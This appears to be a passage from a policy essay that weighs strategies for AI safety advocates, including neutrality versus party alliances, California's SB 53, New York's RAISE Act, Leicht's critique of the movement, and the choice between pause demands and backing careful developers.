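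| Share of the ally's gains later reversed | Chance of unified control needed to match neutrality |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| One fifth | 49% |
| Half | 83% |
| Three fifths | No chance is high enough |

Half may be too pessimistic. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) that a party usually finds it hard to repeal as much as its opponents passed. The record is mixed. Republicans failed to repeal President Obama's health law in 2017, but they cut back many of the 2022 energy tax credits within three years, and Trump canceled Biden's order on AI as soon as he returned to office. A duty to test AI models would probably be easier to repeal than the health law, because millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance and few would defend a testing requirement.

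The calculation favors the neutral group by treating its gains as permanent. Support from both parties makes a law more likely to last but doesn't guarantee it.

### Divided government and a short deadline

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Trump will remain president until January 2029. Neither party will have unified control for those two years, so in this model a group allied with either party has an influence of 0.05, compared with 0.3 for the neutral group.

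An influence of 0.05 is probably too low for an ally of the Democrats, who will choose the subjects of hearings and write the first drafts of bills. But the ally's influence would have to exceed 0.3 to change the answer. That seems unlikely because any AI bill needs Trump's signature and most bills need votes from some Republican senators.

The value of an alliance with the Democrats therefore depends mainly on the 2028 election. Even if nobody reversed its gains, a group allied with the Democrats would match the neutral group over the four years from 2027 to 2030 only if the party had a 77 percent chance of unified control in 2029 and 2030.

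A short deadline can strengthen or weaken this result. If the most important decisions about advanced AI have to be made before 2029, a future Democratic government comes too late to help an ally of the Democrats, and the neutral group has six times as much influence as that ally. In January 2025, the same deadline would have favored an ally of the Republicans, who had just won two years of unified control.

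Some advocates expect the crucial period to come later. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an online essay, cites forecasts that place much of the probability of that period in the presidential term that starts in 2029. On that view, only the next president's term counts. If the Democrats had a 50 percent chance of winning the presidency, and an 80 percent chance of also holding both houses if they won, their chance of unified control would be 40 percent. The ally's influence would then be 0.31, almost the same as the neutral group's. Reversals would also matter less, because a law that Congress repealed in 2033 would already have covered the dangerous years.

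But the last four unified governments all lost at least one house of Congress at their first midterm. If the next one did too, the ally would average only 0.18 over the term. An ally of the Democrats would need the crucial decisions to fall in 2029 or 2030, which is a narrow window to plan around.

### California's second attempt

Some advocates have avoided Congress by working in the states, where one party often controls the whole government. California and New York, both under full Democratic control, passed the best-known laws on catastrophic AI risk.

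In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic senator Scott Wiener that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it and asked a group of experts to study the subject. Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53. For its first months it included only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. This version was uncontroversial. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* notes that nobody had submitted timely opposition and that the previous committee had approved the bill 13 to 0.

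The experts' June 2025 report recommended more openness about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents and independent evaluation, but did not endorse any bill. In CalMatters' transcript of a July hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says that the group included one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047, and that he added several of the experts' recommendations to SB 53. The bill now required large developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

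LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate passed the early version of the bill 37–0 in May. In September the Assembly passed the final version 59–7, and the Senate agreed 29–8. Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the bill before it contained the safety rules. The final version kept some Republican support. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, among those who voted yes.

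In July the main supporting witnesses were Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who helped create what became Google Docs, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, who spoke mostly about CalCompute. Olle returned for a second hearing in September with Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that had recently brought 20 students to Sacramento, according to CalMatters' transcript. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Each main witness had two minutes. Dixon asked how legislators could know that the bill wouldn't stifle innovation, and why the large AI companies had not taken a position.

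The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, lists what Wiener gave up to reduce opposition:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- a maximum fine of $10 million, which fell to $1 million;
- coverage of companies with $100 million in annual revenue, since the main duties now start at $500 million;
- publication of risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, which now go to the state in confidence;
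- whistleblower protection for contractors, who often do the testing.

Anthropic supported the final bill. In its letter, it said the bill would formalize what it and many other leading companies already did, and would stop them from cutting back under competitive pressure. So the law mostly prevents companies from becoming less careful, which is useful but requires little of companies that were already keeping their promises.

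### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The state Senate passed it almost unanimously (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*), and its sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo (New York State Senate, 2025). The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have.

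Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that in the compromise that followed, the sponsors lost the release ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new state office to oversee the law. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

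| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
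| Test for the main duties | Training cost | Company revenue | Training cost | Company revenue |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors | Yes | No |

New York legislators removed the audits before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the other changes. The final New York and California laws both shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's office can write further reporting rules, which no California agency can do.

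Few people liked the change from a training-cost test to a revenue test. A revenue test can miss a company that trains a powerful model with investors' money before it earns much, and City & State New York notes that a cost test would have covered more Chinese developers. California's business groups also objected to a revenue test, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, but they wanted a law based on how risky each model is, while the New York sponsors wanted to cover more companies.

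Federal officials may override both laws. Hochul announced the New York deal a week after Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would also override parts of both state laws, but its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's. The advocates who worked on SB 53 may therefore have some influence on a federal law even if it overrides the state law.

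### How the strategies fared in the states

**Neutrality.** The expert group is good evidence for neutrality. Its members had disagreed about SB 1047, the governor had asked for their advice, and their report changed the contents of a bill. Both sides used the report, as they do the Congressional Budget Office's estimates. SB 53's sponsors presented the bill as carrying out the report, while business groups quoted its warning against judging developers by their size. The legislature ignored that warning and dropped the audits, although the report had stressed independent evaluation. Even so, a neutral group that got this much of its advice into law would have an influence well above 0.3.

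The group's success depended on Newsom, who needed a version of the bill he could sign and had agreed in his veto message that the risks were real. The Trump administration had no such need. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in 2025 the government's standards agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. Neutral experts are in a weak position when the name of their field sounds partisan to the officials they advise.

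**Alliance.** In both California and New York, advocates had a friendly party in full control. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the California Democratic Party among the bill's supporters. But Democratic governors vetoed SB 1047 and weakened the RAISE Act. An influence of 0.7 under unified control may therefore be too high, particularly where the party's leaders also want the industry's jobs and tax revenue. Still, the alliance got two laws passed while Congress passed none.

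**Separate messengers.** Legislators probably found the safety advocates' case easier to accept from Newman, who told them he had sold companies to Google and Apple, than from someone who had never run a business. They could also point to Anthropic's support when other companies' trade groups complained. But neither transcript shows that a messenger changed a vote.

In this calculation, splitting one allied group's budget between a Republican group and a Democratic group does not raise average influence. If each group has half the influence it would have had with the full budget, and each party has a 25 percent chance of unified control, the pair averages 0.21, the same as a single ally. Its influence varies less, because one of the two groups is allied with the party in control half of the time. To match the neutral group, the pair would need an influence of about 0.23 under divided government,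 where the model gives it 0.05. The two groups might achieve this by persuading a Republican and a Democratic senator to accept the same compromise, which neither group could do alone. From January 2027 this will be the most useful thing such a pair can do, as long as both groups describe the same findings.

SB 53 passed its votes unopposed while it dealt with whistleblowers and computing power, but some legislators voted against it once it regulated companies. This supports Leicht's view that quiet bargaining works mainly for policies that impose little burden. A more burdensome policy gives somebody a reason to start a public fight over it.

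Winter and Bullock (2026) are more optimistic in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that some measures would reduce risk without slowing innovation much, and that governments should avoid overregulating now while preparing to act later. Whistleblower protection is a good example, since it burdens a careful company very little and could reveal a danger that no outside tester would find. But a strictly low-profile strategy would probably never produce a ban on releasing dangerous models.

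SB 53 also fits the strategy of divided labor. Encode and other campaign groups sponsored the bill, brought students to the Capitol and took the blame for its politics, while the experts on the governor's panel stayed out of the campaign. The earlier, harsher SB 1047 probably helped by making SB 53 look moderate. At the July hearing, the committee's chair remarked that the line of opponents was shorter than the year before.

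The main danger is that politicians may not distinguish campaigners from experts. Leicht points out that anyone can look up online which side an expert took on SB 1047, and that this is enough to discredit many of them with Republicans. SB 1047 may therefore have made a later bill easier to pass while reducing Republicans' trust in the people who supported SB 1047.

### Leicht's case against the old strategy

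Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the AI safety community won its early victories by reaching politicians first. In 2023 politicians like Rishi Sunak knew they didn't understand AI, and the experts who explained it to them could add their own recommendations. Politicians now believe they understand it and have heard the arguments, so an expert who offers a neutral briefing looks like another lobbyist.

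Leicht argues that a group can still make politicians care if it has strong public support, has a place in a party's program, or asks for something so easy to grant that it isn't worth fighting over. In early 2025 he thought the AI safety community met none of these conditions. It seemed Democratic enough to suffer when Republicans won, but Democrats didn't care enough to defend it. He also warned against giving the same agenda a new name, because Republicans would notice. Advocates would have to give up some of their old demands. The federal testing center fits this, since it changed its mission along with its name.

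Leicht's most disputed advice is to avoid "poisoned" victories, including state laws and coalitions against data centers or job losses. He doubts that state laws will affect how advanced AI develops, and expects opponents to blame the safety movement for every clumsy rule in them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called SB 53 mostly harmless and in many ways good, which suggests that the blame depends on the law. But David Sacks still used the state laws to accuse Anthropic of fearmongering, as Leicht might have predicted.

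Part of the essay is now out of date. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the break-ins had led lawmakers of both parties to float proposals. Leicht's point about voters has held up better, since polls still find that very few of them rank AI as their top issue. The strongest reason to follow his advice is that experts who lose trust in small fights may lack it in the most important one. The main weakness is that saving political capital makes sense only if there will be time to use it. If advocates in California and New York had waited, Congress would have had less state-tested wording to copy.

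### The case for a mass movement

Other advocates think the community's real mistake was trying to persuade only elites. Politicians can safely ignore an expert, but not thousands of voters in their district. On this view, the large majorities who support safety testing will have little influence until some of them are willing to vote, donate or march for it. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that candidates will all sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters who care about the issue have to choose in the primaries. It also argues that the public's existing concern about AI should include the danger of extinction as well as job losses.

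This is the best answer to Leicht's complaint that AI safety lacks public support. But he doesn't think the community should try to build that support. Its organizations, leaders and arguments all developed for small expert audiences, and he considers most of its attempts at public campaigning failures. In September 2025 he published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, with a subtitle describing the field as "summoning spirits it cannot control".

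The main weakness of a movement is that its members may not share its founders' priorities. People who join because of a data center or a lost job will want the movement to act on those problems, and the founders can't dismiss them. The movement could then become large and effective while caring little about engineered pathogens. Like the gun rights movement, it might also become tied to one party, possibly within a few years. Voters in both parties were worried about AI in 2026, so a movement that recruited conservatives early might avoid this, but its founders would have little control over who joined.

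### Stopping developers or backing the careful ones

Safety advocates also disagree about whether to press all developers to stop building more powerful systems or to back the ones they judge most responsible, usually Anthropic.

The strongest reason to demand a stop is that a careful company in the lead is still building the dangerous technology, and its rivals will speed up to catch it. The demand is also easy to explain to voters, and advocates who make it don't need any company's goodwill. However, an American halt would not bind developers in China, and many voters who fear AI also fear losing to China. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht argues that a pause would not work but a coordinated slowdown might. Each company would give up less in a slowdown, but somebody would still have to check that they all complied.

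One argument for backing responsible developers is that their staff understand the newest models. These developers also show outsiders some of their evidence and can tell a legislator that a rule is practical because they already follow it, as Anthropic did for SB 53. The main weakness is that advocates may end up asking only for rules the company is comfortable with. Backing one company also invites accusations of regulatory capture and leaves advocates vulnerable if the company changes course under pressure from investors.

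The two camps can still work together on modest laws. SB 53's registered supporters included Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful models. Both could support the bill because it only required companies to be open about what they were doing. The two camps will find it harder to agree on when the government should use the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model, especially if the model is Anthropic's.
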